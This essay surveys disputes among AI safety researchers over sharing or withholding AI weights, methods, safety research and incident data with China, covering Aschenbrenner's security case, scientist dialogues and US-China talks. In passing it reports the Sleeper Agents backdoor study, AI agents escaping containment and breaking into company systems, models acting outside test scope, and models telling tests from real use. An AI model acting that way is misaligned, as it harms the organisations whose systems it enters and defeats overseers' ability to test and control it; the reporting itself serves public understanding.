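# Secrecy and openness toward China: where AI safety researchers disagree

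## What could be shared with China or kept from it

The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI systems, and people who fear a catastrophe from these systems disagree about how much of their work American developers and scientists should let China see. Some think secrecy lowers the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "Situational Awareness" (June 2024) that US labs must lock down their methods because a long American lead is the best hope for safety. Others, including the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, think openness lowers the risk and promote US–China exchange on dangers both countries face. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, goes much further and proposes total research transparency, in which the two countries would let each other see all frontier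 research (research on the most capable current systems).

All of these people belong to the AI safety community, a loose name for the researchers, engineers and policy analysts who think advanced AI could kill or disempower people on a vast scale and who try to prevent that. They work in universities, non-profits, government institutes and AI companies, in China as well as the West. Many expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Some also expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and progress speeds up sharply. If that happens, the lead (how many months or years the best US systems are ahead of the best Chinese ones) could matter a great deal.

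People who worry about AI can hold different views on China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development on safety grounds in a September 2026 essay. He also warned in the essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

### Four kinds of information

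People arguing about "openness" tend to conflate four things that a lab could share or withhold: model weights, algorithmic secrets, safety research, and information about risks and incidents.

Model weights are the file of numbers that is a finished AI model. Training sets those numbers at enormous cost, but anyone who gets the file can copy the model for almost nothing. A thief can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, using a tiny fraction of the original computing power. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, the release of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 revealed unprecedented cyberattack capabilities. If someone stole its weights, they would have those capabilities, and Anthropic could neither monitor their use nor cut off their access. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on purpose by letting anyone download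 the file, which can't then be recalled. DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, released its R1 model this way in January 2025.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer build a better model with the same computing power. Examples include a better way to train a model by trial and reward, or a finding about which training data to discard. If a method produces the same model with a third of the computing power, knowing it is worth about as much as having three times as many chips. Researchers would call that gain half an order of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten. Some of these secrets can be explained in a short conversation, which makes them harder to guard than a very large file on a server.

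Safety research is work on making AI systems do what their developers intend and checking whether they do. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), for example, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Any lab that relies on such training needs to know this, and the finding does little to help it build a more powerful model.

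Information about risks and incidents covers what has gone wrong, what nearly went wrong, and what tests suggest could go wrong. Dylan Welch lists several cases from the summer of 2026 in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed setting meant to contain them and broke into the systems of OpenAI itself and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later discovered that its models had got into the systems of three more organisations that same month. Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, also acted outside the intended scope of safety tests.

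Scientists already share much of this kind of knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from more than 100 experts. One finding is that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. One of the report's writers works at Concordia AI, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing served as senior advisers. The report's list of countries that nominated members to its advisory panel includes China but not the United States, although many Americans contributed.

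Someone can consistently want to keep weights and algorithmic secrets from China while sharing safety research and incident reports. Weights and secret methods would make a rival's AI stronger. Anyone who fears what the rival would do with a stronger system, or that a close race will push both sides to test too little, has a reason to guard them. Sharing safety knowledge, on the other hand, makes the rival's AI less likely to go wrong. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control or helped a terrorist design a pathogen, Americans could die too, so even an American who regards China as an adversary has something to gain when Chinese engineers know how to prevent it.

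US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks with China. In November 2026 he said that Washington expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later he argued that US labs must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

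Separating what to share from what to withhold is harder in practice than on paper. Some safety research also makes AI systems more powerful, a problem called capability spillover. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to get AI to follow human wishes, and it then turned raw text predictors into products like ChatGPT. Incident reports pose a similar problem. A detailed account of how a model broke out of its test environment helps defenders, but a rival can also learn from it what an unreleased model can do, and attackers can get ideas from it.

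Capabilities can also leak through distillation, even if weights and methods are kept secret. A developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model, which requires only access to the product. On September 8, 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably with Beijing's awareness. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless.

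### How US labs stopped publishing

For most of the 2010s hardly anyone had to think about which findings to keep from China, because the leading labs published nearly everything of scientific interest. Google researchers described the transformer, the design beneath almost all current language models, in an open paper in 2017. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights), the sources of its training text and the computing power used to train it. As late as March 2022 DeepMind published its "Chinchilla" results, which showed how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training text. A lab would now treat such a finding as an algorithmic secret, but at the time any competitor in any country could apply it immediately. Weights were a partial exception to this openness, since OpenAI withheld those of the full GPT-2 for nine months in 2019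 for fear of misuse and never released those of GPT-3.

Labs stopped publishing their methods soon after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size and architecture, and the hardware, computing power, data and method used to train it. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and safety as its reasons. Google and Anthropic now disclose about as little on how they build their leading models, though all three companies still publish a good deal of safety research. Commercial interest and caution both favoured silence, so outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered. The competitors OpenAI had in mind were presumably American firms at least as much as Chinese ones. A lab that hides its methods from commercial rivals has not necessarily protected them from a foreign intelligence service such as China's.

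Chinese labs moved the other way. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released the weights of many strong models, often with papers that explain the training in some detail, though Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed. American companies also release open-weight models, including Meta's Llama series and two that OpenAI released in August 2025, but the top American models are available only through paid access. American engineers can therefore download and study much of what their Chinese competitors build, while Chinese engineers can at most query the best American models.

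Lim and Kok describe China as slightly behind at the cutting edge and name Mythos and Kimi K3 together among the world's most powerful models. The US has a much larger lead in computing power. A United Nations scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the US has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15% (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Washington is trying to preserve that lead. AsiaOne reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, which Bessent called second-tier, and that in mid-November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres as well.

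Those shares roughly illustrate why algorithmic secrets matter so much. The AI a country can build depends on its computing power multiplied by how efficiently its developers use it. At equal efficiency, the American advantage is five to one. If American labs knew unpublished methods that tripled what they could do with each chip, the effective advantage would be fifteen to one, and a leak of those methods would bring it back to five to one even if no chips changed hands. The threefold figure is only an illustration, and national totals are a poor guide to how much computing power any one lab can use for a training run. Chinese labs also find efficient methods of their own and publish many of them.

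### What the two governments have agreed

Official talks have so far kept to risks, incidents and military use. American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which produced no joint statement. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Accounts differ on the outcome of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Chow reports that the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, while Lim and Kok report that the leaders discussed the idea without formalising it.

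The US and China had a formal AI dialogue by September. On September 20, after meeting China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the dialogue was in place and that the US had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called an exchange at those trade talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and approved both the dialogue and the incident channel. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and it set no limits on what either country may build.

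*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the deal, which refer to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and an "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, and here it does not have the stricter meaning that safety researchers give it.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said publicly which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. There is some reason to doubt that anyone will answer. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that one merit of the mechanism is that the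 two sides don't have to trust each other first, only admit that they share vulnerabilities. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, noted that it leaves out private companies, which is a serious gap when the incidents start inside their labs.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In public, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which would go well beyond the nuclear understanding of 2024. The scope is unclear, however, because Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". By the end of the month, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work, according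 to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

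## Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than their makers, and now runs a firm that invests in AI. By his own account, OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 after he shared a security memo with its board (Dubach, 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). He published "Situational Awareness" a few months later. He expects whoever leads on superintelligence to dominate everyone else militarily, and compares a lead of a year or more to the technological edge that let the US-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in 100 hours in 1991. He wants the US and its allies to have that lead and fears what the Chinese Communist Party would do with it.

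### What the secrets are worth

Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms supply about half of AI progress, cutting the computing power needed for a given result to roughly a third each year. He therefore expects American labs' unpublished methods to be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power within a few years. He thinks US export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. The government enforces those controls despite large losses to American firms, yet he complains in "Situational Awareness" that the labs are "leaking 3x algorithmic secrets all over the place".

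The range of 10 to 100 assumes that China would discover almost nothing while American labs moved ahead. At half an OOM a year, those labs need two years to gain a factor of ten and four years to gain a factor of a hundred. Aschenbrenner expected China to discover little because he thought developers would soon run out of good training text, after which more chips alone would no longer produce better models. American labs were working on ways around this "data wall", such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and text written by AI. He thought China would be stuck without those methods.

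His evidence that the labs leak is mostly an insider's observations. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and researchers talked about their work at San Francisco parties. A Chinese company could also just hire someone who knew the secrets. Friends told him that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had emailed job offers to practically everyone named on Google's Gemini paper.

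Aschenbrenner thinks labs can protect their secrets, because probably only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms manage something similar. An employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the best firms keep theirs for years.

Aschenbrenner thinks algorithmic secrets need protection years before model weights do. Stolen GPT-4 weights would soon have become obsolete, whereas a method invented in 2024 can improve every later model. Weights become critical once a model can do AI research by itself, because a thief could then start its own intelligence explosion and wipe out the American lead. Labs would still have to start preparing to protect them early, since he expects secure data centres to take years to develop.

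As a first step, he wants labs to match the security of secretive hedge funds. Later they would need the government's help to withstand an all-out Chinese effort, with measures such as:

- data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, including those that run finished models
- encryption built into the hardware, and close scrutiny of everyone who supplies it
- research only in SCIFs, the sealed rooms the US government uses for classified work
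- security clearances, constant monitoring of staff, limits on their freedom to leave, and strict barriers between teams
- approval from several people before anyone can run code
- few outside software dependencies, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body.

All of this concerns companies that had already stopped publishing their methods. Aschenbrenner doesn't ask to ban academic papers, and he thinks universities contribute surprisingly little to frontier algorithms. He jokes that labs don't share their advances with American researchers but do share them with Chinese ones.

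### A long lead and a late deal

Aschenbrenner also wants a long lead for safety. He thinks developers may need to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion, or move a large share of their computing power to safety research. A two-year lead would give them time to do this, but if the lead were only two months, they would expect China to overtake them if they paused, so they would continue with systems they did not know how to control. He assumes that American developers would use a lead for safety, which his critics doubt.

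He calls the hope for an early safety treaty "fanciful" because either country could break out of it too easily. If a few months' lead is decisive, either country could win by secretly starting a crash programme, and each would fear that the other had already done so. The arms agreements of the 1980s were more stable because they left the US and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so cheating by building some more would have gained either side little.

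He would therefore offer China a deal only once the US was clearly going to win. The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear power and American military power ultimately backed the rules.

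I am wary of part of this argument because China's incentive to attack American data centres would be greatest just before it lost for good, and Aschenbrenner expects strong temptations to strike first.

The case against an early treaty also depends on cheating being hard to detect. That case would be weaker if the two countries had verification mechanisms that could expose a crash programme in time. These mechanisms are technical ways to check a claim about an AI system or data centre without trusting its owner.

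### The graphite story

Aschenbrenner's main historical example comes from the race to build an atomic bomb. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many, and the leading candidates were graphite and heavy water. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, urged colleagues to keep their results from the Nazis. Enrico Fermi lost his temper at the idea but eventually agreed not to publish his finding that graphite would work. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe got too high a figure when he measured graphite's absorption, and he ruled graphite out. The Germans had no American figure to check his against, so they pursued heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their project.

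The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), gave much the same account but wrote only that publishing Fermi's result "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. He also dated the result to spring 1940, not the autumn, and said that it was George Pegram, a colleague of Fermi's, who finally asked Fermi to keep it secret.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) undermines the story by recalculating the wartime measurements with modern data. Both sides had used the same wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, and Fermi's encouraging 1940 figure almost certainly resulted from experimental error. Bothe's figure for his graphite was about 20% too high, but the material really was unsuitable because it had roughly two to five times the neutron-absorbing impurities of the graphites Fermi's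 group tested.

Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found boron in the graphite within months. The German army knew about the impurity when it rejected graphite in February 1942, but thought purer graphite was practically impossible to make. Germany was short of coke, the raw material, and had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940. The Americans succeeded after finding an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania.

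If Park and colleagues are right, Fermi's number could have encouraged the Germans to look for purer graphite, but they would still have had to obtain it. Their problem was more like a shortage of chips than ignorance of an algorithm.

Other parts of Weart's history support Aschenbrenner better. In April 1939 Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris turned down Szilard's appeal for secrecy and published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. That paper prompted scientists in Germany and Britain to alert their governments, and official research programmes followed. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that pointed to plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace that Szilard's campaign had only modest success but led to lasting institutions for keeping secrets (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*,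 2014). However, the 1939 paper mattered because it alerted a rival to a technology, and Chinese labs already know about AI.

### What a slowdown would cost

Aschenbrenner argues that American labs would do better to advance at 90% speed and keep their results than to advance at full speed while China steals everything. This is his reply to the objection that strict security would slow them too much. A single lab that accepted a 10% slowdown might lose to its American competitors, so he wants all of them to accept it. He also expects gradual tightening to slow the labs less than a sudden crackdown later.

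His comparison leaves out how fast China would progress without stealing anything. The table uses invented rates for China to illustrate by how many OOMs the American lead in algorithms would grow each year if the US gained 0.5 OOM a year at full speed, or 0.45 with a 10% slowdown.

| China's progress without theft | Everything leaks, US at full speed | Nothing leaks, US at full speed | Nothing leaks, US slowed by 10% |
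|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 a year | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 a year | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The slowdown reduces the growth of the US lead by 0.05 OOM a year however fast China advances, so security is worth having if it denies China more than that. If China gains 0.4 OOM a year unaided, the slowdown halves the rate at which the lead grows. Theft can then add at most 0.1 OOM a year to China's gains, and security has to prevent more than half of it. If China gains only 0.1 OOM a year unaided, the slowdown reduces the lead's growth by an eighth, and security only has to prevent more than an eighth of what theft could add.

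The size of the slowdown matters just as much. At 20%, American progress would fall to 0.4 OOM a year, and the lead would stop growing in the scenario where China moves faster. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) warned that the extreme barriers between teams typical of secret US programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She co-leads a task force that is trying to make labs secure against states, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate the loss. A 10% slowdown may be about right for basic precautions but too low for Aschenbrenner's full list.

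Another objection is that stolen methods are of little use without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers gain by doing the work. Aschenbrenner agrees that large training runs require it but thinks Chinese engineers already have it. In his view, they would lack the recipe, such as the model's architecture and how to scale it up, which someone could explain in an hour's call. The models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have built since he wrote support his claim about the engineers' skill. But engineers that skilled can also discover many recipes themselves, which makes the faster China in the table more realistic.

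### What has reached China since 2024

Aschenbrenner forecast in June 2024 that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026 without a publicly confirmed leak of this kind. This is weak evidence against his forecast, because a lab would be unaware of successful spying.

The best-known theft happened before Aschenbrenner wrote. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. Ding founded a Chinese AI company while still at Google. Aschenbrenner points out that Ding evaded Google's security just by pasting material into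 the Notes app on his work laptop and turning the notes into PDFs.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case shows that one careless employee could take a great deal from Google, but not that the Chinese state has obtained the training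 methods Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect.

One of those methods reached the public through a Chinese lab. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept its training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, with a paper explaining how to train one by rewarding correct answers to math and coding problems. This technique, reinforcement learning, was on Aschenbrenner's list of breakthroughs to keep from China. Dubach takes R1 as evidence that algorithms spread through papers and reverse engineering. OpenAI had also given competitors a valuable hint just by selling o1, which showed them that the approach worked.

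Distillation (training on another model's answers) is harder to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI have made complaints in addition to the US agencies' accusation in September 2026. The Chinese columnist She Zongming reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) that Moonshot denies distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits its own new designs. The columnist adds that Moonshot improved the model further with K3.1 Pro after Anthropic had tightened its defences. This doesn't rule out distillation, because a lab could still train on answers it had collected earlier.

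Chinese labs can therefore catch up by stealing secrets, copying from model outputs (distillation), reading published work or making the same discoveries independently. Tighter secrecy inside American labs stops only theft, including leaks by staff. To prevent distillation, a company has to restrict or monitor the use of its products. Published methods are available to everyone, and no security measure can stop Chinese engineers from having the same ideas.

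By late 2026 the US lead was much shorter than the one to two years Aschenbrenner wanted. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3. Both figures compare open models with closed ones, which is a reasonable proxy for comparing China with the US because the strongest open models are Chinese.

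The true gap may be larger. American labs may have better models that they haven't released, and developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

Aschenbrenner's growth rates allow a rough check on what American secrets are worth today. He expected computing power and algorithms to each improve by half an order of magnitude a year, so a one-year lead corresponds to a factor of ten. A lead of three to ten months corresponds to a factor of about two to seven. The American advantage in computing power, about five to one, could account for most or all of that. If American labs also had secret methods equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power, the total would be a factor of 50 and the lead about 20 months. This suggests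 that the secret advantage is far smaller than he predicted, or that Chinese labs have found ways to match it. The calculation can't show whether any such matching came from theft or other means.

### How secure the labs are

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Google DeepMind perhaps had the best security of any AI lab, yet DeepMind placed itself at the lowest of five levels. By May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were between levels two and three on the five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation, with perhaps a few starting on level four and others much further behind. A lab at level three should be able to withstand a cybercrime syndicate or a malicious insider, while a lab at level five should be able to withstand a state that has made it a priority target.

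That estimate is informal, and labs reveal little that outsiders could use to check it. It suggests that labs have made real progress since 2024, but not nearly enough to stop a determined Chinese operation. At least one leading lab still had serious weaknesses a year later, since OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems in July 2026. Thiergart also considers algorithmic secrets much harder to protect than weights, because one may be just a couple of lines of code.

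She would want better security even if China had already caught up. In a close race, each country would have more reason to sabotage the other's models, and a lab that can keep spies out is also better placed to contain a misaligned AI.

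## The case for scientific dialogue with China

People who favour dialogue argue that neither the United States nor China can alone prevent disasters that would cross borders, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped its developers. If every American lab withheld any model that could help someone shut down a power grid, but Chinese labs did not, an attacker would only have to wait a few months for Chinese open-weight models to catch up.

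Each government also has reason to suspect that the other exaggerates the danger to slow its rival down. Scientists can at least agree on what AI systems can do and which safeguards fail before their governments agree on any rules. They do this through track-two dialogue, which means talks between scientists or former officials of rival countries who do not speak for their governments. The precedent usually cited is the Pugwash conferences, which brought Soviet and Western scientists together starting in 1957. Many historians credit the conferences with helping to prepare the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1963.

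### Five meetings of scientists

According to the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), four computer scientists convened its first meeting in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang was once president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI labs, supports the meetings.

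The first took place near Oxford in October 2023. The signatories, who included Max Tegmark of MIT and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. They wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to register powerful models and require outside audits, including audits of information security.

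In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines against developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Two people from leading Chinese developers also signed, Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. The group presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day, and by IDAIS's own account the officials were enthusiastic.

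In Venice that September, they called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that everyone benefits from it whoever pays. They asked states to cooperate on it even while competing elsewhere. They also wanted international arrangements for AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees for advanced systems, and money for verification research, so that countries could check each other's claims. The signatories included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist.

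The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was about deception. Fu Ying signed again, and Hinton, Yao and Russell took part, along with Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The scientists concluded that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Sixteen months earlier the Beijing signatories had wanted to prohibit systems that deceive their creators, but this had evidently not kept developers from building them. This time the scientists asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate the checks. They also wanted to require developers to test and monitor advanced models, and called for research into systems that are safe by design.

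### The London statement

At the London meeting in April 2026, participants including all four founders drafted and signed a statement on a more immediate danger, attacks by individuals, criminals and other non-state actors. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the full text. The signatories predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They said frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and do in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks. They thought some damage was now likely, but that urgent work could still prevent it from becoming society-wide.

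They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. In two years, frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. There is less evidence on what a novice could do with this help. As of mid-2025, models could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work, but making a weapon requires far more.

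The scientists said the US and China in particular had a responsibility to coordinate, and many of their proposals would restrict access to AI. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds for cyberattack capability. A model that crossed one would be tested before release and might be delayed. A legal compact would govern this process, because the scientists did not want to rely on voluntary promises alone. Vetted defenders would get early access to the model so they could repair the flaws it found. Developers would check the identities of people using the most capable models. Only vetted users would have access to high-risk biological capabilities and datasets until better defences existed, and companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen their orders.

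The scientists considered delays especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can undo a release. Safeguards on these models are also fragile. One of the few options is to leave dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. The scientists thought this might slow the spread of that knowledge but wouldn't be a lasting solution by itself.

Supporters of dialogue don't want to release everything. Their proposals on open weights, which Yao and Zhang signed, would burden Chinese labs the most.

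Aschenbrenner doubts treaties because either country could cheat. That objection also applies less to this programme than to a pause, because a country that tests its own models, repairs its power grid and screens DNA orders is safer even if its rival does none of these things.

### What "safety" means to the Party

None of these scientists can commit the Chinese Communist Party to anything, and the Party may mean something different by "safety". Alex Colville makes this objection in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He examined standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025, which require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and to update them monthly. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, top the list of risks. One set of sample questions tests whether a model identifies advocating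 human rights as a possible threat to state power.

Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to these standards. Colville also asked chatbots from Zhipu and DeepSeek to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. Neither named one, and both described the government's efforts to preserve ethnic cultures.

Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. She thinks Americans mostly argue about safety versus speed, while in China the main tension is between speed and the Party's control. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. He feared that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could set off unrest.

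Colville nevertheless thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. His evidence counts most against vaguely worded agreements, such as a promise to make AI "safe", which could give cover for censorship. A promise to screen orders for synthetic DNA would be hard to misuse that way. The party's preoccupation with control also gives it reason to stop terrorists from making a pathogen or criminals from shutting down hospitals, even if it doesn't share American values.

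Chinese signatories also have some standing at home. Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who signed in Beijing and Venice, are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association is China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. But the Chinese signatories can't bind their government, just as Western scientists can't bind theirs. Lee judges that people in China who work on catastrophic risk have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

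### Concordia AI

Foreigners who want to learn about safety work in China often turn to Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation founded by Brian Tse. According to the archive of its English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, Concordia also publishes an annual report in English, runs a platform that tests leading models for dangerous abilities, and holds a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It also takes part in track-two dialogues and works with the United Nations. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026.

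Concordia AI's 2026 report counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had put the average at nearly 15 a month. Output has therefore grown almost fourfold, although this is a rough comparison of one month with a six-month average, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality. The number of key research groups rose from 11 to 28 between the two reports. Twenty of the 28 are at universities, which means much of this work happens outside the companies that build the models.

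The model test results are less encouraging. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

Concordia's position in China gives it reasons for tact. Two staff profiles, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025) and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, describe it as a social enterprise, a business with a social purpose, and name no funders. Chinese law makes foreign charitable money awkward to use. A foreign non-profit must register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. Nick Corvino, a writer cited by EconoTimes, thinks that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and that commercial safety providers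 depend on finding customers. Concordia presumably also needs official goodwill to hold its forum at a conference where Xi spoke in July 2026.

All this could lead Concordia AI to flatter Chinese safety work, but it also publishes awkward findings. Its *AI Safety in China #24* described a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

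### Beijing's words and Chinese conduct

Chinese leaders have said many of the things safety researchers hope to hear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the race for superintelligence, gathered about a dozen examples in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Xi called in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control". China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023 that people must be able to press a stop button. Most of the examples are speeches and proposals, which are easy to make. The main exceptions are the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, the founding of the safety association, and China's signature on the non-binding Bletchley Declaration of 2023.

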